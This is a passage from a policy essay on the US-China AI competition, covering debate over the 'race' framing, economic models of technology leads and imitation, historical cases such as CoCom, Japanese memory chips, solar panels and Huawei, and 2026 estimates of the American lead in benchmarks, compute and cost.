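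Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in an outlet this authoritative. It is an essay, not a decision, and Qing Yuan does not propose slowing down. The essay blames export controls and exclusive clubs, created by countries it does not name, for destroying trust and blocking cooperation on military AI. A follow-up on the journal's website, 求是网's *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (2026) ("Building a just and reasonable system of global AI governance together"), recommends starting with less sensitive subjects such as disaster relief and public health.

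The essay can support either side of the American debate. It weakens the sceptical argument that China is not racing to superintelligence because its leaders do not believe in it. A government that takes an intelligence explosion seriously has more reason to want to reach superintelligence first, and also more reason to fear that anyone will do so carelessly. Three days after the essay appeared, Trump met Xi in Shenzhen and said afterwards that they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent added that both wanted humans to stay involved in military decisions. China's own record of the meeting is short and adds little, but the meeting does at least show that two governments competing hard can discuss limits.

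### Who promotes the race story

*An AI race for strategic advantage* (Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2018) distinguished the story of a race from an actual race and warned that each carried its own risks. ÓhÉigeartaigh has since concluded that the actors who built and promoted the story of a US-China race to superintelligence were almost entirely American-linked. In April 2026 he and three co-authors circulated *When the chips are down*, a study of technology companies as power brokers in the "AI race". One of the four wrote the Transformer article, which sets out much of the evidence.

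That evidence is mostly a record of what people said and what they stood to gain. According to Transformer, Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officers in 2017 of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company would need billions of dollars of public money to match it. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. The day after Trump's inauguration in 2025, Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the president that America must win "the AI War". His company had won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022. OpenAI's submission on the AI Action Plan mentions China more than 30 times to support requests ranging from data centres to looser copyright rules. Companies have also cited competition with China to argue against regulation.

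This matches one of Glaser's routes to a needless race, in which groups with inside knowledge and something to sell exaggerate the threat. The match does not prove that the threat is false. Altman's claim about a secret project seems to have been unfounded, but China's AI ambitions are publicly documented, and Zhou Li had no American contract to win. American companies also disagree about what the race requires. Anthropic wants tighter chip controls and Nvidia wants to sell chips to China, yet both argue that their position would help America win.

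In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, published on the website Lawfare, law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue that AI competition is not a race because it has no finish line. In their view, the US could secure a lasting win only by permanently disabling China, through conquest or the threat of annihilation, and no official admits to wanting that. They also suspect that talk of a race is self-fulfilling, because each side's investment looks aggressive to the other.

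Their warning about self-fulfilling talk is persuasive, and the missile gap is an earlier example of the danger. Their argument about the finish line proves less than they suggest. The naval race before 1914 and the nuclear race had no finish line, and Richardson described exactly this kind of endless contest. The argument counts against people who promise a final victory, but it doesn't refute the claim that the two countries are arming against each other.

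Most critics of the term "arms race" accept that the US and China are rivals. Lewis writes that "there is clearly competition", and Graylin calls the rivalry real and its risks genuine. Supporters of the American effort can therefore drop the term and keep most of their argument, which is that the two countries distrust each other, are developing a technology with serious military uses, and don't want to depend on each other for it.

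We can judge how much American activity is a reaction to China by imagining that Chinese AI development stopped tomorrow. The chip controls would lose their purpose, and the Pentagon would lose its main reason to hurry. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would still try to beat each other, and their investors would still want a return. A passage in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) places the real race to AGI among companies based mostly in the United States. Premise 1 is therefore well supported for military AI and for the trade measures around chips, but doubtful for frontier models, where American companies face the strongest pressure from one another. American law could remove that pressure, but an agreement with Beijing would not.

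## When a technology lead lasts and when it is lost

How long an American lead can last depends on how fast each country advances on its own (premise 3) and how fast China can copy (premise 4). Economists have studied the two speeds together since the 1960s, mainly to explain why some poor countries catch up with rich ones and others don't.

### Two models of catching up

*Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth* (Nelson and Phelps, 1966) begins with the example of American farmers. Well-educated farmers adopted new methods early because they could judge from the technical literature whether a method would be profitable. Less educated farmers sensibly waited until they had seen it work on other farms.

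Nelson and Phelps modeled this in two ways. In their fixed-delay model, farms use the best method that was available a fixed number of years earlier, and education shortens the delay. In their gap-closing model, farms close a constant share of the remaining gap each year, and education raises that share. They thought the gap-closing model was somewhat more realistic, because people have more reason to hurry when they have many profitable methods left to try.

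In the gap-closing model, a follower ends up growing as fast as the frontier, however slowly it copies. A slow copier falls back at first, but this leaves it more to copy, and its gains from copying rise until they match the frontier's growth. After that, the gap stays large but constant in percentage terms.

Krugman (1979), in *A Model of Innovation, Technology Transfer, and the World Distribution of Income*, reached a similar result for trade. In his model, companies in a rich North invent new goods at a steady rate. Companies in a poorer South invent nothing, but each year they learn to make a constant share of the goods that only the North can make. As Grossman and Helpman (1989), in *Endogenous Product Cycles*, restate the result, if the number of goods grows at rate *g* and the South copies at rate *μ*, the North ends up as the only maker of a share *g*/(*g* + *μ*) of all goods. With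 5 per cent growth and 10 per cent copying, that share is a third. The North loses each monopoly after ten years on average, but new ones keep replacing them. Its higher wages depend on these monopolies, so it has to keep inventing to maintain those wages.

Krugman took the rates of invention and copying as given, whereas Grossman and Helpman derived them from companies' decisions. A Northern company develops a product only if it expects to earn back the cost before somebody copies it, and a Southern company copies only if the profit will cover the reverse engineering. The two rates therefore affect each other. Using a model of this kind, Lai (2008, *The International Product Cycle and Globalization of Production*) found that the North invents faster when the South learns to imitate faster. This can happen when production moves south and frees skilled Northern workers to develop something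 new. Lai assumed free trade and a South that never invents, neither of which describes the chip industry in 2026. Still, the result is a reason for caution about premise 4, because measures that slow Chinese copying could also slow American progress, for instance if Nvidia loses sales that would have paid for research.

### A worked example

A simple version of these models gives a formula for the size of a lead. The numbers below are illustrative, and nobody has measured these rates for AI.

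The leader's technology level, *A*, grows at rate *g*. The follower's level, *B*, grows at rate *h* through its own research. The follower also closes a share *f* of the gap each year, called the imitation rate, by copying, buying or learning from the leader.

dA/dt = gA

dB/dt = hB + f(A − B)

Let *r* = *B*/*A* be the follower's level as a fraction of the leader's. Growth in *B* raises *r* and growth in *A* lowers it, so

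dr/dt = (dB/dt)/A − gr = f − (f + g − h)r

The fraction stops changing when the right-hand side is zero, which happens at

r = f/(f + g − h)

If *g* is larger than *h*, this is less than 1, and *r* moves towards it from any starting point. When *h* = 0, it equals the share of goods that Krugman's South can make.

The lead time is the number of months before the follower reaches the level the leader has now. Once *r* has settled, both sides grow at rate *g*, and the follower stands where the leader stood *L* years ago. In *L* years the leader's level grows by a factor of e^(gL), so this factor must equal 1/*r*, which is 1 + (*g* − *h*)/*f*. Taking logarithms gives

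L = ln(1 + (g − h)/f)/g

These are continuous rates. A leader with *g* = 1 multiplies its level by about 2.7 each year, and one with *g* = 2 by about 7.4. If the leader stood still, a follower with *f* = 1 would close 63 per cent of the gap in a year, and one with *f* = 0.5 would close 39 per cent. For a follower that only copies, so that *h* = 0, the formulas give:

| Leader's growth (g) | Imitation rate (f) | Follower's level | Lead time |
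|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1/2 of the leader's | about 8 months |
| 2 | 1 | 1/3 | about 7 months |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1/5 | about 10 months |
| 2 | 0.25 | 1/9 | about 13 months |

When the leader's growth rate doubles from 1 to 2 and the imitation rate stays at 1, the follower drops from half the leader's level to a third, but its lag shrinks from eight months to seven. Faster progress can widen the gap in capability while shortening the gap in months, because the leader makes more progress each month. The US lead in capability may therefore have grown even if China has moved from eight months behind to seven.

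This result depends on the gap-closing model. If copying takes a fixed time, say because a chip factory takes three years to build whatever happens at the frontier, faster progress leaves the lead time unchanged and widens the capability gap even more. The result also depends on the follower's own research. If *h* and *f* are both 1, a leader that raises *g* from 1 to 2 goes from no lead to a lead of about four months.

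The formula also caps the lead time at 1/*f* years, so against a follower with *f* = 1, no amount of American innovation produces a lead of more than a year. A longer lead requires slower copying, and each extra month is harder to gain than the last. Anthropic's target for 2028 was a lead of 12 to 24 months. With *g* = 2 and a follower that only copies, a 12-month lead requires an imitation rate of about 0.31, and a 24-month lead requires about 0.04, which means cutting the remaining copying by a factor of eight. At *g* = 1 the two figures are 0.58 and 0.16, so a two-year lead is easier to hold when the technology moves slowly, though it is worth less in capability.

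If *g* is 2 and new controls halve the imitation rate from 1 to 0.5, the follower's fraction falls halfway to its new value in about three months. Real controls work more slowly, because chips bought before the rules changed keep running for years. A lapse in enforcement would undo the leader's gain about as quickly as the controls produced it.

A lasting lead requires that the leader's own progress stay faster than the follower's and that copying stay slow. If copying speeds up, the lead shrinks but survives. If the follower's own progress becomes faster than the leader's, the follower eventually overtakes, and the old leader can then copy from it.

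### Why some technologies are hard to copy

A follower may be too far behind to make use of what it sees. Benhabib and Spiegel (2002), in *Human Capital and Technology Diffusion*, therefore compared the gap-closing model with a "logistic" one, in which the benefit from copying also depends on how advanced the follower already is:

dB/dt = hB + fB(1 − B/A)

Here, if *f* is larger than *g* − *h*, the follower settles at 1 − (*g* − *h*)/*f* of the leader's level. Otherwise, its level as a fraction of the leader's shrinks towards zero. With *f* = 1 and *h* = 0, the follower settles at half the leader's level if *g* is 0.5, but its fraction shrinks towards zero if *g* is 2.

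Benhabib and Spiegel tested both versions on the productivity growth of 84 countries from 1960 to 1995, and the logistic one fitted better. They estimated that in 1960 a country needed about 1.8 years of schooling per adult to gain on the United States. Of the 27 countries below that threshold, 22 fell further behind over the next 35 years. By 1995 the threshold had risen slightly, and only Mali, Mozambique, Nepal and Niger were still below it. A threshold this low is no obstacle to China as a whole, but a single technology may have a much higher one. The most difficult machines in chipmaking are a plausible example.

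Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli, who study military technology, argue that such thresholds have risen. *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (*International Security*, 2018) compares Germany's attempt to match British battleships before 1914 with China's attempt to match American stealth fighters. They conclude that weapons have become so complex that globalisation and computer espionage no longer make up for the difficulty of copying them.

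Much of that difficulty comes from tacit knowledge, the know-how people gain from experience and can't fully write down. In the interview *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way* (Gady, 2019), the Gillis said a fatal mistake can be as small as an impurity in a cast turbine blade or a cooling hole of slightly the wrong diameter. Stolen plans rarely cover such details, and the people who know them are spread across thousands of jobs. The Gillis said China had worked on fighter jet engines since the 1980s and had spent more than $20 billion on them in the previous decade, yet its most advanced engines still exploded in ground tests. In The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019), they also noted that stealth technology had spread little, although the physics behind it dates from the nineteenth century.

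The Gillis' evidence shows that copying is slow, but not that it fails. China has since put its own engines into its J-20 stealth fighters. The Gillis were also too confident about cheaper weapons. In the same interview, they said the expectation of widespread drone warfare had faded, but within a few years Russia and Ukraine were attacking each other with enormous numbers of cheap drones. Their theory works best for machines that have to be nearly perfect, and poorly for products that only have to be good enough.

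AI involves both sorts of product. An EUV machine needs thousands of precise parts, and the staff of ASML and its suppliers have the experience needed to build it. A trained model is a file that a thief can copy exactly, and a rival can distil it without its builders' experience. The imitation rate should therefore be much lower for chipmaking tools than for models. Anthropic estimates that the American lead is larger in chips than in models, which fits this pattern.

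### Learning by doing and leapfrogging

The worked example treats *g* and *h* as fixed, but in many industries they depend on who is already ahead. A factory that has made a million chips wastes a smaller share of them than one that has made a thousand, an effect economists call learning by doing. The leader sells more, so it learns more, and its lower costs help it sell still more. AI could strengthen this effect. If models do more and more of the research that produces better models, *g* rises with the leader's level, and the follower's fraction never settles unless its own progress also speeds up.

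*Leapfrogging in International Competition* (Brezis, Krugman and Tsiddon, 1993) explains how countries can lose a technology lead even though experience protects it. While a technology improves gradually, learning by doing keeps the leading country ahead. Occasionally, a breakthrough produces a new technology that is better once people have equal experience with it, but starts out worse than the old one in expert hands. Companies in the leading country turn it down because they already do very well with the old technology. In the poorer country, wages are low and nobody is expert in the old technology, so the new one is worth trying. If it has enough room to improve, the follower eventually passes the leader.

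"Leapfrogging in International Competition" (1993) uses Holland as its historical example. In the eighteenth century Holland was rich from shipping, banking and trade and had little use for cotton spinning, which the somewhat poorer English took up. In the figures the paper cites, Dutch income per person was about 50 per cent higher than British income in 1700 and lower by 1820. The paper also suggested that Japan might be overtaking the United States, just as Japan was entering a long stagnation, so the theory explains past reversals better than it predicts new ones.

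The model depends on leading companies rejecting a technology that everyone can see will improve. They reject it because whatever one company learns soon spreads to its domestic competitors, so no company gains by going first. That describes eighteenth-century spinners better than Google or Nvidia, which are large enough to pay for years of losses on a promising design and keep most of what they learn. But export controls can have the same effect as low wages in the model. A Chinese lab that cannot buy the best American chips has a reason to work on immature alternatives that American labs, which can buy good chips, sensibly ignore.

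### The Soviet Union under the CoCom embargo

In January 1950, Western governments set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, to keep communist countries behind in technology. Its members agreed on lists of goods that their companies could not freely sell to those countries. By 1982, CoCom had fifteen members, including Japan and most of NATO, according to the CIA's *Soviet Acquisitions of Western Technology and Its National Security Implications* (1982). CoCom lasted until 1994.

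The United States was far ahead in computers for most of that time. Goodman, in *Soviet Computing and Technology Transfer*, calls its lead "overwhelming" by the mid-1960s. At the end of 1969 the Soviet government decided to copy the System/360, a family of computers IBM had announced in 1964. Soviet-bloc factories began producing their versions around 1972, when IBM was already selling the next family. The copies worked, but a country that copies finished machines starts years behind the leader.

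In the mid-1980s, the CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* put the American lead at three years or more in internal memory and more than ten years in high-performance magnetic storage. An American company had delivered the first commercial supercomputer in 1976, and the CIA did not expect a Soviet one before 1985. Its analysts saw progress in Soviet computing, but they thought the West was moving so fast that the gap would grow slightly for the rest of the decade.

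Another CIA report, from 1986, estimated that Soviet chipmakers were eight to nine years behind, according to the American Foreign Service Association's *Cold War Insights for Evidence-Driven Tech Competition Today*. The number of transistors on a leading chip was doubling about every two years, which makes *g* in the formula about 0.35. If the Soviet industry made no progress of its own, a steady lag of eight and a half years corresponds to an imitation rate of about 0.02, meaning that its purchases and spying closed only about 2 per cent of the gap each year. If it did make some progress of its own, the imitation rate was even lower.

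Both conditions for a lasting lead held, but it is doubtful how much credit CoCom deserves. A Hoover Institution paper comparing the Soviet and Chinese cases reports that analysts mostly blame the Soviet lag on failures inside the Soviet system, and that even studies designed to measure the effect of export controls found no substantial effect. An American Foreign Service Association article quotes CIA economist James Noren, who recalled that the agency was "consistently bearish" about controls. Washington often failed to get other countries to cooperate, and the Soviets usually found substitutes within their own bloc. *Minding the Gap*, a University of Maryland thesis on the 1960s, gives the embargo a larger role and concludes that policies on both sides widened the gap.

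The Soviet system was bad at using the technology it obtained. According to ChinaTalk's *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, the main difficulty was spreading and allocating scarce computers, more than acquiring them. The historian Chris Miller told Freethink's *Why the USSR and China fell behind the US* that American chipmakers also had suppliers and cheap labour across several continents, and a vast civilian market that paid for research and large-scale production. The Soviet industry had neither the market nor the supply chains. The Soviet case can therefore prove only so much about China, which has an enormous civilian market and makes much of the world's electronics.

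The best-known breach of the embargo shows that leaks of manufacturing equipment and know-how matter most. Mastanduno (2025) recounts how American analysts in 1987 found unusually quiet propellers on Soviet submarines, which made the submarines much harder for NATO to track. Toshiba of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway had sold the Soviets advanced milling machines in violation of CoCom's rules. Some of a maker's know-how is built into a machine tool, so the buyer can get results without learning everything the maker knows. The CIA's analysts had a similar worry about computers, and singled out complete, ready-to-run factories and detailed production know-how as acquisitions that could change their forecast. Feith's concern about chipmaking equipment in 2026 rests on the same reasoning.

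### Japan and memory chips

American companies invented dynamic random-access memory (DRAM), the chips that hold the data a computer is working on, and sold nearly all of it in the early 1970s. By 1986 Japanese companies had roughly three-quarters of the market. Intel, which began selling DRAM in 1970, left the business in 1985.

Copying was easy at first because American firms licensed their patents to Japanese firms and anyone could buy American chipmaking equipment. But copying alone could only have brought Japan level with the United States, not ahead. Between 1976 and 1980, the Japanese government and five large electronics companies ran a joint research programme on advanced chips, with the government paying about 40 per cent of the cost. Japanese banks lent cheaply, and the companies kept building factories during downturns when American firms cut back. In 1980, a manager at Hewlett-Packard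 reported that memory chips from his best American supplier failed more than four times as often as the Japanese ones. By then Japan was improving its memory chips faster than the United States was, and both conditions for an American lead had failed.

*Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow, 1994) measured how much chipmakers learned from experience, using data on seven generations of DRAM from 1974 to 1992. Each doubling of a company's cumulative output cut its costs by about 20 per cent. A company learned about three times as much from making a chip itself as from a competitor making one, but its competitors together made far more chips, so it still learned a great deal from their experience. Japanese companies learned no faster than others.

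Two of their findings help explain why American experience gave so little protection. First, knowledge passed between companies in different countries as easily as between companies in the same country, whereas Brezis and colleagues had called it crucial to their model that learning stays within a country's borders. Second, experience with one generation of chips clearly helped with the next in only two of the seven generations. Every few years the competitors started again almost level, and the one most willing to invest won.

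Washington responded in September 1986 with the US-Japan Semiconductor Agreement. Japan promised that its companies would stop selling chips below cost, and a side letter recorded the American expectation that foreign firms would have a fifth of the Japanese market within five years. In April 1987 President Reagan decided that Japan was breaking the agreement and put tariffs of 100 per cent on $300 million of Japanese goods. Foreign firms reached the expected share at the end of 1992. In memory chips, however, the agreement mostly raised prices, which hurt American computer makers and brought Japanese chipmakers large profits. The restraints on Japan also helped another follower, Samsung of South Korea, to expand, because the agreement did not bind it. Samsung had entered the business with designs licensed from the American firm Micron, and by the early 1990s it was the largest maker of DRAM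 in the world.

The second part of the response was SEMATECH, a research consortium that fourteen American chip companies founded in 1987. The Defense Department contributed about $100 million a year, and the members matched it. Irwin and Klenow's *High-tech R&D Subsidies* (1996) found that members cut their total research spending by about $300 million a year compared with non-members, and took this as a sign that they were sharing results each would otherwise have paid to discover. The saving isn't evidence of faster progress, and it suggests that the public money did not add to total research. SEMATECH also tried to rescue GCA, once the leading American maker of lithography machines, but GCA closed in 1993. A Dutch company later gained a monopoly on the world's most advanced lithography.

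American companies regained the largest share of the world chip market in 1993, mainly through microprocessors. Rivals were slow to copy Intel's processors, partly because Intel, which had let other firms manufacture its earlier ones, kept its new 386 design to itself from 1985. Software written for Intel chips also would not run on most rival designs. Japanese companies lost the memory chip market to Korean ones, and Micron was the only American exception. The episode therefore does not show that the United States can win back a lost technology, because it recovered through a different product.

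### Solar panels and telecoms equipment

Engineers at Bell Labs in New Jersey made the first practical silicon solar cell in 1954, and American, Japanese and German firms led the industry for most of the next fifty years. Chinese firms made about 1 per cent of the world's cells in 2001 and more than half by 2011. The International Energy Agency's *Special Report on Solar PV Global Supply Chains* (2022) put China's share above 80 per cent at every stage of manufacturing.

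Nobody tried to stop the copying. European and American equipment makers sold complete production lines to any customer, and the founder of Suntech, the first big Chinese producer, had trained at a leading solar laboratory in Sydney. German solar subsidies created demand just as the new Chinese factories needed buyers. Local governments in China supplied cheap land and credit, and far more companies entered than could survive. Suntech's main subsidiary went bankrupt in 2013. But the survivors had made so many panels that they now had the advantage in learning by doing. US tariffs imposed in 2012 protected part of the American market but did not slow anyone's learning. Chinese companies have since set world records for cell efficiency, so the first condition has failed as well as the second.

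A solar cell is much simpler than an AI chip, and in 2005 a newcomer could get nearly all the know-how it needed by buying the production machines. Chinese companies can't equip an advanced chip factory this way because EUV machines are not for sale to China. This is the best reason to doubt that China will take the lead in chips as it did in solar panels.

China also caught up in telecoms equipment, the switches and base stations that carry phone calls and data, even though this technology is closer to AI in difficulty. Beijing gave foreign companies access to its market in exchange for joint ventures that transferred technology. Huawei, founded in 1987, began by reselling switches from Hong Kong and was soon designing its own. In 2003 the American company Cisco sued Huawei for copying software, and Huawei admitted that its products contained a small amount of Cisco's code, which it removed.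 Chinese state banks lent billions of dollars to Huawei's foreign customers. Huawei spent a tenth or more of its revenue on research, year after year, while its North American competitors struggled after the telecoms crash of 2001. Lucent merged with the French firm Alcatel in 2006, and Nortel of Canada went bankrupt in 2009. In 2012 Huawei overtook Sweden's Ericsson to become the largest company in the industry.

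Huawei started by copying but pulled ahead through its own progress, helped by competitors who had slowed down. The United States began restricting it only after that, putting it on the Entity List in May 2019 and cutting it off from chips made by TSMC a year later. Huawei's phones depended on those chips, and the company's revenue fell by 29 per cent in 2021, but it remained the world's largest maker of telecoms equipment. The controls did much more damage where Huawei still relied on technology in which others led than in telecoms equipment, where it had taken the lead.

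## How large the American lead is and how far chips explain it

A lead in AI can be measured in at least four ways, whereas market share was the obvious measure for memory chips and solar panels. The four are lead time on capability tests, the compute ratio, the cost of an answer of a given quality, and the share of use. These measures gave very different results in 2026. American models were somewhere between six weeks and eight months ahead on tests, the United States had roughly five to ten times as much compute as China, and Chinese models were often cheaper for routine work. Anyone who accepts premise 2, that compute largely decides who has the best AI, has to explain why the United States had such a small lead on tests with so much more compute.

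### Lead time on capability tests

Estimates of lead time begin with models from both countries taking the same tests. Because some tests are harder than others, evaluators combine the results with item response theory, a method from school examinations that estimates the ability of the students and the difficulty of the questions together. In the version that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) uses, a model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

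p = 1/(1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

CAISI then rescales ability so that 400 extra points mean ten times the odds of solving a task. In its April evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) scored the Chinese model at 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260. That gap means GPT-5.5 has about 14 times the odds of solving a given task, so V4 would have about a 7 per cent chance on a task that GPT-5.5 has a 50 per cent chance of solving. V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier, so CAISI put the lag at about eight months.

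The research group Epoch AI uses a similar method for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Every model at the frontier of that index since 2023 has been American. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months, in data through December 2025.

Both figures measure the time since American models were as good as Chinese ones are now. Lead time is strictly the time until China reaches the present American level, which is longer if China is improving more slowly. A gap in points also doesn't convert reliably into months. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) puts the average gap between open-weight models, which anyone can download, and closed ones at 8 ECI points. But according to Epoch AI, the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that pace 8 points would take about seven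 months. Because new models raise the frontier in jumps, the same number of points can equal four months at one time and seven at another.

Some tests have become so easy that the best models score almost the same on them. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu (now Z.ai), scored 98.6 per cent on a set of school olympiad problems, and that Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 99.5 per cent. On PortBench, a private test in which a model rewrites software in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42 per cent and Mythos Preview scored 80 per cent.

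Developers also choose which tests to publish and may train their models to do well on them. V4 looked only about two months behind on the tests DeepSeek chose. CAISI committed to its tests before seeing the results, which is the right safeguard. But outsiders can't check its private tests, and CAISI is part of one of the two competing governments.

The most quoted figure for the American lead, a percentage gap between models' scores, is the least useful for estimating the lead in months. The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reports that the index put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 per cent in March 2026, although American private investment in AI was 23 times China's. As Fortune (2026) explains, the percentage comes from Arena scores, which rank models by users' votes between pairs of answers. If the leader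 has 1,500 points, 2.7 per cent is about 40 points, and voters would prefer its answer about 56 per cent of the time. The scale's zero point is arbitrary, so adding 1,000 points to every model's score would cut the gap to 1.6 per cent without changing any model. The gap of "around 3 percent" in China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from October, can't be converted into months either.

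Comparisons of public models leave out models that labs have not released. Zhipu's Tang Jie warned in January 2026 that the gap may be widening because American companies have many unreleased models, according to eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*. Anthropic's staff, for example, had Mythos Preview by 24 February 2026, but the public did not get a model of about the same strength, Fable 5, until June.

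### Kimi K3

On 16 July 2026 the Chinese start-up Moonshot announced Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters and was the largest open-weight model at the time. Artificial Analysis (2026), a benchmarking firm, ranked it third in the world, behind Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Axios (2026) responded with the headline *China just erased America's AI lead*, and Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, described American AI policy as at a crossroads.

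*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026), puts K3 about 1.5 months behind the US frontier on the Artificial Analysis index and 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on a preliminary ECI score. The Artificial Analysis index gives more than half its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems, which K3 does well. ECI adjusts for how hard each test is, and K3 did poorly on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, where it scored below an American model seven months older. On scaling01's trend lines, Chinese models would match Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced it. That projected gap is about twice the current gap on ECI.

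Cyberattack skills, which matter most to the military side of the contest, showed a wider gap. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and CAISI tested K3 on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. K3 never gained full control of the program, while the best American models did so on an average of 20 flaws. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, and the American models reached step 28.5. K3 could still do harm, since it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

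| Chinese model | Basis of the estimate | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | DeepSeek's choice of tests | about 2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | CAISI, five subject areas | about 8 |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | CAISI, overall ability | about 6 |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Artificial Analysis index, by scaling01 | about 1.5 |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | ECI, by scaling01 | 4.4 to 5.3 |

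Broader and less public tests show a longer American lead. A fair estimate for mid-2026, before OpenAI released GPT-6, is four to eight months. The lead may have narrowed over the preceding year. In cyber skills, at least, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put leading open models four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

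### The compute ratio

Analysts usually count compute in H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's peak arithmetic speed by that of Nvidia's H100. By this count the H20 equals only 15 per cent of an H100, even though it is strong at inference, so the unit understates China's capacity to run AI models for its users.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* added up China's chips by source and got 2.8 million H100-equivalents, out of about 20 million worldwide. The ratio depends on which sources count as Chinese. The table below assigns all the remaining chips to the United States.

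| Chips that count as Chinese | Running total (millions) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Made in China | 0.90 | 21 to 1 |
| + legal imports | 1.36 | 14 to 1 |
| + smuggled chips | 1.82 | 10 to 1 |
| + chips rented abroad | 2.84 | 6 to 1 |

Most of the disagreement between published ratios of American to Chinese compute comes from the last two rows of the table. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records that 72 per cent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, a ratio of about 7. This counts compute by location, so China's share excludes what Chinese companies rent elsewhere. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives China 15 per cent and the rest of the world 10 per cent, which leaves 75 per cent for the United States, a ratio of 5. Anthropic's paper gives a ratio of 11, on the assumption that controls are tighter.

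A country's share of the world's chips depends on whether they are counted by owner, location or user. If ByteDance rents a processor from Oracle in Malaysia, the chip is American by owner, Malaysian by location and Chinese by use. Use is the right basis for comparing who can build the best model, but it is the hardest to observe because cloud companies don't publish how much Chinese customers rent. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives estimates from 0.67 million to 9 million H100-equivalents, and the upper figure would give China about half the world's compute. ChinaTalk's own 90 per cent range for the Chinese total is 1.8 to 4.8 million, which allows a ratio of American to Chinese compute anywhere from 3 to 10. A separate ChinaTalk estimate, based on what Chinese models would need for training and inference, also came out near 2.8 million, which gives some support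 to the middle of the range.

### Cost and share of use

To measure cost at equal quality, CAISI compared V4 with GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model of similar strength that did not cost far more per token. For the tasks both models solved, it added up the cost of the tokens each one used at its developer's listed prices. V4 was cheaper on five of seven tests, and its cost ranged from 53 per cent below the American model's to 41 per cent above. In September 2025 CAISI had found DeepSeek's models behind on cost as well as performance, so China's position on cost had improved within a year.

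A company's listed price can differ from its costs, since it may sell at a loss to win customers. The method also ignores tasks that only the stronger model can do, though these are a minority for many buyers. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens, Chinese AI labs are tightening*, quotes a founder of Larridin, which tracks how businesses use AI. He said that Chinese models handle around 75 per cent of the engineering tasks Larridin sees "reasonably well", at a fifth of the American price.

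Each country's share of use depends even more on the measure. CAISI (2025) found that a month after its release, Kimi K2 Thinking had been downloaded only a tenth as often as DeepSeek's R1 at the same age, but downloads don't show whether anyone uses the model. Several of the most popular models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, are Chinese, but most people who use Claude don't go through OpenRouter. According to Epoch AI, China's six leading AI firms earn about 10 per cent of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI, though revenue undercounts the use of free models.

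### The case that compute decides

Amodei's argument from scaling laws concerns the size of the final training run, but Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that labs spend most of their compute on experiments. Researchers have to check whether a new method still works on larger models, so a lab with ten times the chips can test more ideas at more realistic sizes. Some methods, including the Transformer design behind modern language models, also save more compute as models get larger. This may be why Google and OpenAI, which had plenty of chips, produced the Transformer-based language model, the scaling laws and the reasoning model.

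Labs also use chips to serve customers, whose revenue pays for more chips. A lab that can't serve its customers loses that revenue and what it would have learned from their use. In July 2024 DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said that money had never been the problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem", according to Time. But Kyle Chan told a House committee in April 2026 that limited capital, as well as export controls, restricts other Chinese labs' access to compute. If AI models take over more of AI research, compute will also substitute for researchers.

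Epoch AI's essay examines whether a lab with a tenth of the compute could make up for the shortfall. Inventing better methods doesn't favour the poorer lab, because the richer one can run more experiments and pay researchers more. OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior researchers about twice what DeepSeek does, even after adjusting for price differences. Copying methods helps, but the richer lab can copy too, especially from open models. Distillation favours the lab that is behind, and could plausibly reduce the compute it needs several-fold. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that these approaches together narrow a tenfold gap but don't close it.

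### The case that chips matter less

Chinese labs have had the strongest reason to reduce the computation their models need, and some of their reductions are large. In the standard design, a model compares each token with all the others, so a text twice as long needs four times as many comparisons. Chinese labs found ways to limit the comparisons to the most relevant tokens. Brendan Burke, an analyst at the Futurum Group, told Fortune that this cut the calculations by roughly a factor of ten. But Amodei's reply about V3 applies here too, since American labs can use the same methods on more chips.

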